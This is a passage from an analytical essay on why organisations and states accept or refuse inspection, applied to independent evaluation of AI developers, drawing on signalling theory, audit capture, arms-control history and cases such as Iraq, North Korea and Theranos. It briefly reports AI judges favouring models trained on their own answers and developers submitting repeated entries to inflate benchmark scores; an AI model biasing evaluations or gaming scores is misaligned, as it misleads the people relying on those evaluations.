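In the models so far, a host has seen its result and is deciding whether to publish it. But a host usually has to agree to let evaluators in before anyone knows what they will find. This is closer to a problem that Kamenica and Gentzkow studied in 2011. As the economist Hedlund summarises it, a sender who initially knows no more than the audience decides what information to generate and commits to revealing all of it.

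A clean finding from an honest test raises a rational audience's opinion, and a bad finding lowers it. These changes cancel out when weighted by how likely the audience thinks each finding is, so the test can't raise the audience's opinion on average. If people expected the test to improve their opinion, they would already hold the better opinion.

In the opening example, g was 20 and b was 100. For the changes to cancel, outsiders must expect a clean finding with probability q such that 20q = 100(1 − q), which gives q = 5/6. For example, the host's reputation might be worth 120 when outsiders are certain its technology is sound and nothing when they are certain it isn't. At a probability of 5/6, it would be worth 100, and a perfect test would either add 20 or take away 100.

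The host may know more than outsiders do. If it puts the probability of a clean inspection at p, its expected change in reputation is 120p − 100, which is positive only if p is above 5/6, the outsiders' estimate. A host that agrees with outsiders gains no reputation on average, and it still risks leaks and spends staff time on the inspection. So reputation alone gives a host reason to accept inspection only if it thinks a clean result is more likely than outsiders do.

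Outsiders can work this out too, so a version of the 1981 argument applies again. Suppose two thirds of hosts are confident, with p = 0.95, and a third are doubtful, with p = 0.6. Outsiders can't tell which hosts are which, but they know the proportions, so they know the average p is 5/6. No one offers a material benefit, the test is perfect, and leaks and hosting together reduce a host's payoff by 7. If only the confident hosts accept, outsiders infer that any host that refuses is doubtful and value it at 0.6 × 120 = 72.

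| Host | Reputation if it refuses | Expected reputation if it accepts | The same, minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 72 | 114 | 107 |
| Doubtful | 72 | 72 | 65 |

The confident host accepts and the doubtful one refuses, as outsiders expected. Refusing now lowers a host's reputation by 28, from 100 before anyone asked to 72. The opening example set this penalty (r in the rule) to zero, which assumes that outsiders learn nothing from a refusal.

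The confident host's reputation rises from 100 to 114 when it agrees to the inspection, and a clean finding adds only another 6, so the host gets most of its gain before the evaluators have looked at anything. This tempts hosts to announce generous access and narrow it later, so outsiders have good reason to wait for the terms of access before giving a host credit.

### When a test pays on average

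A host can gain on average from a test, even if it knows no more than outsiders, when its payoff jumps once their confidence reaches some level. Say a government will buy a system only if it is at least 90% sure that the system is sound. If it is only 5/6 sure, or about 83%, it won't buy. A perfect test leaves the government's belief unchanged on average, but raises the host's chance of a sale from zero to about 83%.

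A weaker test suits this host even better. A test that passes every sound system and five out of nine unsound ones returns a clean finding about 93% of the time. After a clean finding, the government is exactly 90% sure that the system is sound, so it buys. The government knows how weak the test is and has made no mistake, but the host has raised its chance of a sale by choosing a test that misses more than half of the unsound systems. A buyer can prevent this by requiring more certainty or by specifying the test.

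By the same reasoning, trusted hosts have a motive to refuse inspection. If the government were already 95% sure, it would buy without a test, and an inspection could only put the sale at risk.

The other exception is a host that controls what the evaluators publish. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests sometimes prove inconclusive. He announces only good results, so buyers can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. With the reputation values above, suppose that half of all evaluations are inconclusive and that the host publishes only clean reports. A sceptical audience then lowers a silent host's reputation from 100 to about 86. A bad finding now lowers the host's reputation by about 14 instead of 100, but a host with an inconclusive result loses about 14 as well.

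With an audience that sceptical, the average host still gains nothing. But if outsiders ignore a missing report and leave the host's reputation at 100, the average host gains about 8, because it gains 20 from each clean report and loses nothing when it withholds the others. Controlling publication therefore benefits hosts on average only when the audience is too trusting.

People who see only published results can miss most of the unfavourable ones, as happened with antidepressants. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with what appeared in journals. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that suggested success,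 and only 3 appeared as failures. A doctor who relied on the journals would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials, while the agency had counted 38 in 74. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the difference came from companies withholding papers and how much from journals rejecting them.

### Whether people notice what is missing

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or leave the report blank. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Participants played 45 rounds with changing partners. If everyone had reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom supposed, senders would have reported every number above 1,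 and receivers would have treated a blank as a 1.

Senders did report high numbers, but they withheld low ones more often than the theory predicts. They had good reason to, because many receivers overestimated the withheld numbers, and senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average. Jin and colleagues add that this lack of scepticism appeared when players did not get repeated feedback. People seem able to learn that a withheld number is likely to be low, but only after being shown many of the withheld numbers.

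The same thing seems to happen outside the laboratory. Film studios usually show new films to critics before release, but sometimes they withhold them. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), found that withheld films earned more at the American box office than similar films that critics had reviewed. The extra earnings didn't appear abroad or in DVD sales, where reviews were already out. So some filmgoers failed to ask why there were no reviews, even though a ticket is cheap and they soon see the film for themselves.

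Most people get little practice at judging what a refusal means when the technology is dangerous, because they never find out whether the AI developer that declined an evaluation had something to hide. Regulators, insurers and specialist journalists see more cases and can follow them up, so a refusal should harm a host's reputation more with them than with the general public. A host that depends mainly on the public's opinion may be able to refuse with little harm.

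### Inspection as respectable behaviour

Sociologists have a different explanation for inspection, in which the information it conveys hardly matters. Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society regards them as proper. A company sets up a safety department because serious companies have one and it would look negligent without one, whether or not the department prevents any accidents. The organisation gains *legitimacy*, which is outsiders' acceptance that it is entitled to do what it does.

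*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes how organisations come to resemble one another. Governments and powerful customers press them to adopt the same practices. Professionals who trained at the same places carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next. When managers don't know what works, they copy organisations that seem successful. Such copying is likely in AI evaluation, because the methods are immature and nobody can yet show which ones prevent harm.

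On this account, a host accepts inspection because respectable peers do, and would accept it even if the inspectors learned nothing. Meyer and Rowan also thought such organisations try to keep inspection away from their real work, since a close look might show how little the official structure has to do with it. A conforming host would therefore welcome visits, certificates and signed agreements, but be much less willing to grant deep access.

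Signalling and imitation both fit much of what hosts do. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each committed to embedding independent evaluators. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the companies did so under public and political pressure. According to the signalling explanation, if one leading developer admits evaluators, a rival that refuses them looks as though it is hiding something. A rival that admits them may also just be copying the leader. Counting hosts can't settle which explanation is right, because in both cases each new host makes it more awkward for others to stay out.

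A better test is how people respond when they discover that an inspection doesn't separate good hosts from bad ones. If hosts are signalling, the confident ones should switch to paying for a harder inspection, and outsiders should stop giving credit for the old one. If hosts are conforming, they should carry on for as long as respected peers do. Some governments invite election observers and then cheat in front of them, which suggests that a good deal of conformity is possible, though a government may also hope that the observers will miss the fraud.

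Evidence from other fields is mixed. British companies that kept their audits when they could have dropped them had better credit ratings. This supports the signalling explanation, since keeping an audit showed confidence only once companies could refuse. Tolbert and Zucker (1983), however, studied American cities that adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935, and found that a city's characteristics predicted fairly well whether it adopted the rules early, but not whether it adopted them late. They concluded that early adopters had needed the rules, while later ones adopted them because a proper city was by then expected to have them. Inspection could follow the same course, with confident hosts volunteering first and the rest joining once refusal looks odd. Outsiders would then learn less each year from a host's agreement.

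### Buying credit with weak inspections

If outsiders give credit for inspection without checking how good it was, a host can earn that credit without a rigorous inspection. It can pick a friendly evaluator, limit what the evaluator sees and hold back an awkward report. Kalkar and colleagues argue that leading AI developers are in a position to do this, because they largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. Kalkar and colleagues have an interest in the matter, since they work for organisations that promote or perform independent evaluation, but some of the developers' own documents support their claim about control over publication.

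OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and they may not disclose confidential information, which includes the contract's terms, the outputs of unreleased models, and the evaluators' own work based on those outputs. OpenAI explains that it reviews reports to protect secrets and check facts, and it lists several critical-minded evaluators whose work it has cleared, including METR and Apollo Research. But the excerpts do not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing approval. They allow research based on the public version of a model, so an evaluator can sometimes repeat a test, but only after the decision to release has been made.

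OpenAI also offers to pay all its evaluators, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the result. This removes the crudest form of pressure. But an evaluator that earns a hypothetical $500,000 a year from a developer and hopes to be invited back for four more years could lose $2 million by displeasing the developer, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. Evaluators also risk their reputations if they write lenient reports, which gives some protection. That risk wasn't enough to protect against lenient ratings before 2008 from the credit rating agencies, which took their fees from the issuers of the securities they rated.

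Evaluators can also favour a client without meaning to. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) worry about firms that sell training data to AI developers and also rank their models. They used two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to stand in for two such firms. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a smaller model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged the two copies on 805 questions. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 51% of the time, and Claude chose its own copy 61% of the time. The ranking therefore changed with the judge, although neither judge had any money at stake. However, AI models tend to favour text that resembles their own, and human experts might be less biased, or biased in other ways.

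*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) simulates paid evaluation in a market with six imaginary developers, their customers and funders, and a regulator over 40 monthly rounds. In the "evaluator capture" version, the evaluator gets part of its income from fees. Developers can pay to submit up to ten entries a round and keep the best score, and the evaluator's paying customers see new tests early. The best of ten equally good but noisy entries scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Repeated entry has also happened in practice. Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the ranking site Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4.

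Dave and colleagues ran the capture version 30 times with developers following fixed rules, and only twice with language models making the strategic decisions. In the two language-model runs, the gap between test scores and what customers experienced grew by 0.011 and 0.008. Market concentration, on a standard index, rose by 0.041 in the rule-based runs and fell by 0.029 in the language-model runs. They regard neither result on concentration as established, and describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. It also leaves out most of what matters for inspection, because no developer in it can refuse evaluation and the evaluator never softens or buries a finding. The arithmetic of repeated entries gives a clearer lesson without a simulation.

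### Making the credit harder to buy

The best evidence for a remedy comes from Gujarat in India, where large polluting factories had to undergo yearly environmental audits by auditors they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. For half of them, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

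The experiment introduced random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve on its own. The audits were also compulsory. A voluntary scheme that adopted the same rules would lose some members, because a host that doubts it would pass may accept an evaluator only if it can influence them. Outsiders would learn more from inspections of the hosts that stayed, and would also learn something from which hosts left.

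American states have begun to take some control over who evaluates AI. Kalkar and colleagues report that a Connecticut pilot lets the state select up to five verification organisations, and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Under a federal bill introduced in July 2026, evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess those developers every six months. Licensing keeps out the worst evaluators, but if developers can choose among the licensed ones, those evaluators still compete to please them. Gujarat's auditors needed a licence both before and during the experiment.

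Publishing the terms of an evaluation is easier and needs no law. Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators declare their financial ties to the companies they rank. A host could go further and announce, before the work starts, who will test what, who is paying, when the report is due and who can stop it. Outsiders would then know that a report ought to exist, and its absence would count against the host, as Grossman and Milgrom described. Leading medical journals adopted this idea in 2005, when their editors began to refuse trials not registered in advance. Registration hasn't ended selective reporting, but it lets outsiders find the gaps. That helps only if somebody looks for them, and the receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues readily excused senders who disclosed nothing.

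Cooling-off periods deal with jobs rather than fees. An evaluator who hopes to work for the host later has a reason to be gentle. After the collapse of Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief had worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. A similar rule for AI would have greater drawbacks, because few people can evaluate a frontier model well and most of the other jobs that use their skills are at the developers. A long ban might keep good people out of evaluation altogether, but a short one would at least stop evaluators from negotiating a job with a developer while they are still writing their report on it.

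## What hosts want to keep hidden

A host that turns evaluators away may be hiding a violation or a bad result. It may also be protecting a lawful secret, such as a product design, the layout of a military base or its customers' data. An AI developer's most valuable secret is usually its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Both kinds of refusal count as *concealment*, but in the decision rule a violation lowers p (the chance of a clean finding), while a lawful secret raises s (the expected loss from leaks).

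A host may refuse an inspection to protect lawful secrets or to hide a violation. Outsiders see the same refusal in both cases and usually hear the same explanation, because a dishonest host can also claim to be protecting secrets. Suppose outsiders think that one host in five is hiding a violation, that those hosts refuse a thorough inspection 95% of the time, and that honest hosts refuse it 40% of the time to protect their secrets. A refusal then raises the probability of a violation from 20% to only 37%. If inspectors could protect secrets so well that honest hosts refused only 5% of the time, a refusal would raise it to 83%. Protecting lawful secrets therefore brings in more honest hosts and makes the dishonest ones easier to spot.

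In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising its aircraft industry. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* describes how Canada withheld much of the information that might have cleared it, which made it look guiltier. Canada complained that the World Trade Organization's procedures gave business secrets too little protection. The panel hearing the case declined to infer that the missing details of one aircraft sale would have hurt Canada's case, but the appeal body wrote in 1999 that it might well have done so.

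### The window between reassurance and exposure

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because they have lawful secrets to protect. An inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also show a rival how to attack. This risk can prevent an agreement even when both sides would save money and keep the same relative strength. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state with no other secrets to protect could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect everything.

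In their model, one state (the host) could arm in secret, and another (the monitor) rewards it for not doing so. The reward might be a concession in a dispute or an end to sanctions. If we fix the size of the reward and ignore discounting of the future, the host keeps to the deal when

**[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × D ≥ λ × V − k**

- λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds before the monitor can react.
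- τ is the level of transparency, measured as the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- D is the reward, which the host loses if the monitor detects the attempt or the new weapons appear.
- V is how much better off the host would be with the weapons than if the monitor caught and punished it.
- k is the cost of the attempt.

With the invented values λ = 0.2, D = 40, V = 150 and k = 6, the host expects to gain 24 and lose 8 + 32τ if it cheats. It therefore complies only if transparency, τ, is at least 0.5, the minimum that can reassure the monitor.

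The host also needs to know that the monitor won't exploit what its inspectors learn. Suppose the deal is worth 45 to the monitor and an attack is worth 10 + 50τ, because a better-informed attack does more damage. The monitor would rather attack if τ is above 0.7, so the host won't allow more transparency than that. The monitor needs at least 0.5 to be reassured, so any level between 0.5 and 0.7 supports a deal. If inspections revealed more, so that an attack was worth 10 + 80τ, the host could safely allow only about 0.44. No level of transparency would then satisfy both sides, although both would prefer a deal to an arms race. In general, **a deal is possible only if the least transparency that reassures the monitor is no more than the most the host can safely allow**.

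Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing useful for an attack, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The host could open up completely, and the monitor would see any cheating as soon as it began. The monitor could then respond as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one.

How much a host reveals by admitting inspectors depends on what they must look for, what else they would see on the way, and what kind of country the host is. To check a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs, inspectors need to visit only a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning the material into weapons is harder to check, because that work is quick, fits on many military bases and can pass for ordinary explosives testing. A country with a free press and privately owned reactors gives away little, whereas a closed state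 whose army runs the reactors might also reveal corruption, dissent or weak defences.

### Evidence from three arms races

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without any inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the powers could check on each other through spies and newspapers. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because a factory making civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers and only inspectors could have kept watch on that. Inspection was known to work, since the Allies had used it on Germany after 1919. But Britain refused to be inspected because it wanted to hide how far its stocks of war material had dwindled, even though this broke no agreement. In cabinet papers that Coe and Vaynman cite, the minister in charge of the navy feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France that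 Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worth little.

The Cold War offers a closer comparison, because the same two rivals negotiated twice over the same missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet or American missile facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. The second round produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which replaced visits anywhere with a narrower set of inspections, including continuous monitoring of a missile factory. A sensor there could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had also concluded that its generals opposed inspection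 mainly to hide waste and incompetence. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds, so the agreement can't be credited to the new inspection methods alone.

Coe and Vaynman's third case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when the United Nations required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but also where he slept. They also wanted to question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still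 had weapons, and that belief contributed to the 2003 invasion.

The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Fear of exposure got in the way of an agreement at some point in each race, but it didn't necessarily cause all of that spending.

### Objections to the window

Historians disagree about what kept Iraq from cooperating with inspectors. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which also draws on the regime's captured records, finds that the main obstacle was Saddam's belief that sanctions would continue whatever he did. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had handed over his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread". The records support fear of exposure as a motive mostly for the later 1990s, especially after 1998, when the Clinton administration had made clear that it wanted him gone. *Cheater's Dilemma*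 (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) adds that revealing more about past weapons work made an end to sanctions less likely, and that denying that work also kept them in place. Iraq's motives may have changed over time. But if Saddam saw almost no material benefit in complying, a deal would have required a believable promise to end sanctions as well as better protection for his secrets.

Some critics think arms control itself is naive. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, argues that states with hostile aims will not give up weapons they consider essential to those aims, and quotes a book by Colin Gray subtitled *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. In Coe and Vaynman's model, hostile aims don't prevent a deal as long as the monitor detects cheating early and responds. But NIPP also complains that Washington usually avoids confronting violators in order to protect the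 agreement, and this objection is harder to answer with the model. In the example above, if the monitor acted on only half of the attempts it detected, the minimum transparency needed to deter cheating would rise from 0.5 to 1, so even a host that opened every site would be only just deterred.

Vaynman puts more weight on domestic politics in her later work. In her 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible. That would fit the Soviet change of mind under Gorbachev.

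Another weakness in the evidence is that officials who don't want inspectors have good reason to cite security concerns, whether or not they believe them. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this problem by using private records, since British ministers and Saddam's advisers had little reason to invent a fear of exposure when talking among themselves. Internal Soviet records are harder to get, so Soviet motives are less certain.

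### Inspectors who can keep secrets

One way to make hosts more willing to accept inspection is to send inspectors who report only whether the host has complied. This works only if the host trusts the inspectors, and the CIA's infiltration of the UN inspection teams gave Iraq good reason not to.

Carnegie and Carson study how international bodies earn this kind of trust, mostly from governments that hold intelligence about other countries' violations. These governments face what they call a disclosure dilemma. Publishing the intelligence could get the violator punished but could also reveal how the government obtained it. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders then had the graves dug up and the remains scattered. Removing the sensitive details rarely solves the problem, because those details make the claim believable.

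A body with secure files and strict rules on who can read them can receive evidence in private, check it, and publish only its conclusion. The UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted rules of this kind, and the United States then gave it intelligence that helped to indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. Carnegie and Carson estimate that almost half of international organisations have some process for protecting sensitive information.

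*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) presents statistical evidence that when the IAEA got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The agency gained other powers in the same period, so the effect of secrecy is hard to isolate. The finding also concerns governments that inform on others. A host deciding whether to reveal its own secrets faces a similar choice but has more to lose if the inspectors report something bad.

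Secrecy also gives informants influence over the inspectors. A government can pass on intelligence about its enemies and stay silent about its friends, and outsiders can't check the evidence behind the inspectors' conclusions. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, still considers intelligence sharing critical to verifying arms control, but acknowledges that it creates risks for the intelligence agencies and the inspectors. One of those risks is that a host will think inspectors who accept intelligence from its enemies are working for those enemies.

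### Showing part of a site

*Managed access* makes inspections easier for hosts to accept by limiting what inspectors see at a site. The best-known version is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another. The host may clear away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may have the inspectors pick rooms at random instead of touring the whole building, and it may restrict the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way.

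Suppose a drug company has a secret manufacturing process in one of twenty rooms. Inspectors who choose five rooms at random have a 75% chance of missing it, but they are just as likely to miss a nerve agent laboratory that occupies a single room. Restricting the chemical analysis creates a similar blind spot. The Novichok nerve agents used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals until 2020, so an instrument set to report only listed chemicals would not have reported them at the time. Nobody knows how well managed access would work in a real dispute, because no member demanded a surprise inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

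The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons protect their secrets more simply, by leaving whole sites out of inspections. All five have voluntary agreements with the IAEA. The American one, in force since 1980, excludes activities "with direct national security significance". The US government lists the remaining sites, the agency chooses which of them to inspect, and the government can remove a site from the list. The agreement was partly meant to reassure countries without nuclear weapons that American companies would bear the same commercial burden of inspection as theirs. Inspectors can confirm that civilian material at the chosen sites is still there, but they learn nothing about the weapons programme. That is acceptable because nobody is asking them to, but the same exclusion would make an inspection useless for finding out whether a host was secretly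 making weapons.

### Testing AI without taking it away

AI developers worry mainly about theft and leaks, and those risks vary with the kind of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set them out in a matrix for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. One side of the matrix lists six types of access, which range from sending the model questions to working with its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. The other side lists seven risks:

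- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

The framework rates the severity of each combination, matches the risks with protective measures, and assigns those measures to the developer, the evaluator or both. This makes it harder for a developer to refuse everything by citing "security" in general. A developer worried that an evaluator's login might still work after the contract ends, for example, can close the account on time instead of refusing the test. The ratings draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts rather than on a count of actual thefts. Google, which develops such models, supported the project. The matrix covers only private evaluators and independent researchers, so it doesn't settle how much a government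 institute should see.

The simplest way to protect a model's internals is to have evaluators examine them on the developer's premises. The evaluators work in a secure room, on computers with no internet connection, and take away only what the developer has checked. Casper and colleagues suggested similar arrangements when arguing for white-box audits. Evaluators can then study the weights without being able to copy them, but they see only what the developer has loaded onto the machines. The developer may also learn their test questions by watching them work, and could use its checks on what they take away to hold back bad news.

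Secure enclaves protect both sides' secrets. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't normally read. The developer loads its model, the evaluator loads its questions, and a program that both have approved runs the test and releases only the score. This is useful when the questions are secret, as they may be in a government test of what a model knows about nuclear weapons. But both sides have to trust the chip's maker, and an evaluator who sees only a score can't investigate a strange answer.

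Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, uses mathematics in place of a trusted chip. The developer first publishes a digital fingerprint of its model, which commits it to a specific set of weights without revealing them. It can then prove that the model with that fingerprint produced a given result on an agreed test. If users can also check the fingerprint of the model they are using, the developer can't submit a safer model for testing than the one it gives them. Producing the proof takes far more computing power than running the test, which makes the method hard to apply to the largest models.

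Both methods confirm the answer to a question someone has already thought of. They suit routine checks for known dangers better than searches for new ones, where evaluators usually need to explore and change their plans. Neither method shows how the developer uses the model internally or whether its staff act on warnings.

### Admitting inspectors while hiding something

A host can admit inspectors and still conceal a violation by directing them to a place where nothing is wrong.

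Before 1991, Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA inspectors who regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Israel bombed the site in 1981, Saddam ordered his scientists to avoid foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies, and they secretly worked on several ways to enrich uranium. By 1986 they had separated uranium isotopes, and the following year they formed a group to build a bomb, based at Tuwaitha itself. The inspectors could visit only the parts of the complex that Iraq had declared. Mohamed ElBaradei, later the IAEA's director general, compared the agency to "a beat cop with a blindfold", according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*.

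After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a bomb within six months. The IAEA later established that Iraq had planned to use the highly enriched fuel from its inspected reactors. Inspectors counted that fuel in November 1990 and found it all in place. Their finding was correct, but it did not cover Iraq's enrichment programme or its plans for the fuel.

This failure changed how people judged later inspections. Before the 2003 war, a commentary from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, warned that sending inspectors back under softer rules would create a false sense of security, as the inspections before 1990 had. The commentary assumed that Iraq still had weapons programmes to find, but by then Iraq had none. Iraq's earlier deception had made its denials hard to believe even when they were true.

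The IAEA responded by looking beyond what states declared. It began to use satellite pictures, intelligence and dust samples, and later gained wider rights through the Additional Protocol. Hibbs complains in *Intel Inside* (2012) that the agency's specialists changed the inspection system quietly and didn't explain the changes even to its member states.

North Korea was an early test of the new methods. In 1992 it told the agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single run in 1990. It opened the plant to inspectors, who took samples. Separated plutonium slowly produces americium, so the proportion of americium shows roughly when the separation took place. The samples indicated several runs between 1989 and 1991, and the plutonium didn't match the waste that North Korea had presented.

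The inspectors then asked to see the two suspected waste sites, which could have shown how much plutonium was missing. In February 1993 the agency showed its board American satellite photographs of the sites, which North Korea had apparently tried to disguise. North Korea refused access, saying the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work, and objected that the agency was relying on an enemy's intelligence. The next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An honest state still technically at war with the United States might also have kept inspectors away from military sites, so the refusal alone proved little. The samples made North Korea's explanation much harder to believe, but inspectors could not tell from them how much plutonium it had kept. American intelligence thought it might be enough for one or two bombs.

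Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018), which relies heavily on former employees, describes a state inspector's visit in December 2013 to Theranos, a Californian company that claimed to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. The inspector spent her time in an upstairs laboratory full of ordinary commercial machines and found only minor problems. The company's own device, the Edison, was in a laboratory downstairs, where staff had orders not to enter or leave while she was in the building.

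Official documents support part of this account. In September 2015 a former laboratory worker, Erika Cheung, wrote to the federal regulator about failed quality checks. Inspectors examined the Edison's records that autumn and reported repeated failures of those checks. In January 2016 the regulator told Theranos that its laboratory posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in a 2018 complaint that Theranos had used its own device for only about 12 of the more than 200 tests it offered. These documents establish that the Edison was the part of the business worth hiding, but we have to rely on the former employees for what happened during the 2013 visit.

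Theranos ran many of its tests on commercial machines that it had altered to work with small samples. At her trial in 2021, its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, testified that the company had kept this from its business partners because the alterations were a trade secret. Rivals could have copied the alterations, but telling the partners about them would also have revealed that the company's own device couldn't do most of what they thought they were paying for.

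## Which states admit inspectors: the statistical evidence

Iraq and North Korea are well documented because inspections there went badly. Far fewer people write about the many countries that let inspectors in without trouble, so the famous cases can show that a motive sometimes matters but not how often. To measure how often, researchers compare many states, usually using lists of which states joined which agreements and when.

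### How to read such studies

Researchers first have to decide what counts as admitting inspectors. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and has never ratified it, but applied it voluntarily until early 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021 under its nuclear deal with the major powers. Counting only ratified agreements would record Iran as refusing throughout, although it applied the Protocol for about seven years in total. Counting signatures would include agreements that are not yet in force. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists Algeria's Protocol, signed in 2018, as still not in force at the end of 2024, whereas Angola's took effect the day it was signed in 2010.

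States may also decide together. According to Rockwood's *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (2018), Sweden ratified in 2000 but did not apply its Protocol until April 2004, when every EU member had ratified. The EU then had 15 members. If a study treats their shared starting date as 15 independent decisions, its results will look more certain than they should.

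Most of these studies report hazard ratios or odds ratios. The hazard is the chance that a state which hasn't yet joined does so in a given year. If 20% of the remaining fuel importers join an inspection agreement each year, against 10% of the remaining other states, the hazard ratio is 2. The odds are the share of a group that has joined divided by the share that hasn't, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's.

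| Time since the agreement opened | Fuel importers that have joined | Others that have joined | Hazard ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 67% | 41% | 2 | 3 |
| 20 years | 99% | 88% | 2 | 12 |

After 20 years nearly all states have joined, and the importers are only 1.13 times as likely as the others to have joined, even though the odds ratio is 12. The same behaviour produced both odds ratios, so an odds ratio means little unless we know the underlying shares.

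Neither ratio shows that importing fuel causes a state to join. Suppliers prefer cooperative customers, so the importers may have been more willing to admit inspectors even before they bought fuel (a selection effect).

Researchers can't measure motives directly, so they use proxies. Trade is often the proxy for material benefit, because a state that trades more has more to lose from an embargo, but it may also have more industrial secrets to protect. Democracy is even harder to interpret. A democracy may accept inspection because its voters approve, because its allies reward it, or because most of what an inspector would see is already public. If a study finds that democracies accept inspection sooner, any of these could be the reason.

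### What the Additional Protocol adds

Under an ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and inspectors check the declaration. Iraq's secret programme showed how much inspectors could miss this way, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model for the Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA, the protocol gives inspectors new rights to enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and to follow the whole fuel cycle from uranium mines to waste. According to NTI (2021), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, the state must also report its fuel-cycle research and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, and give inspectors visas valid for at least a year.

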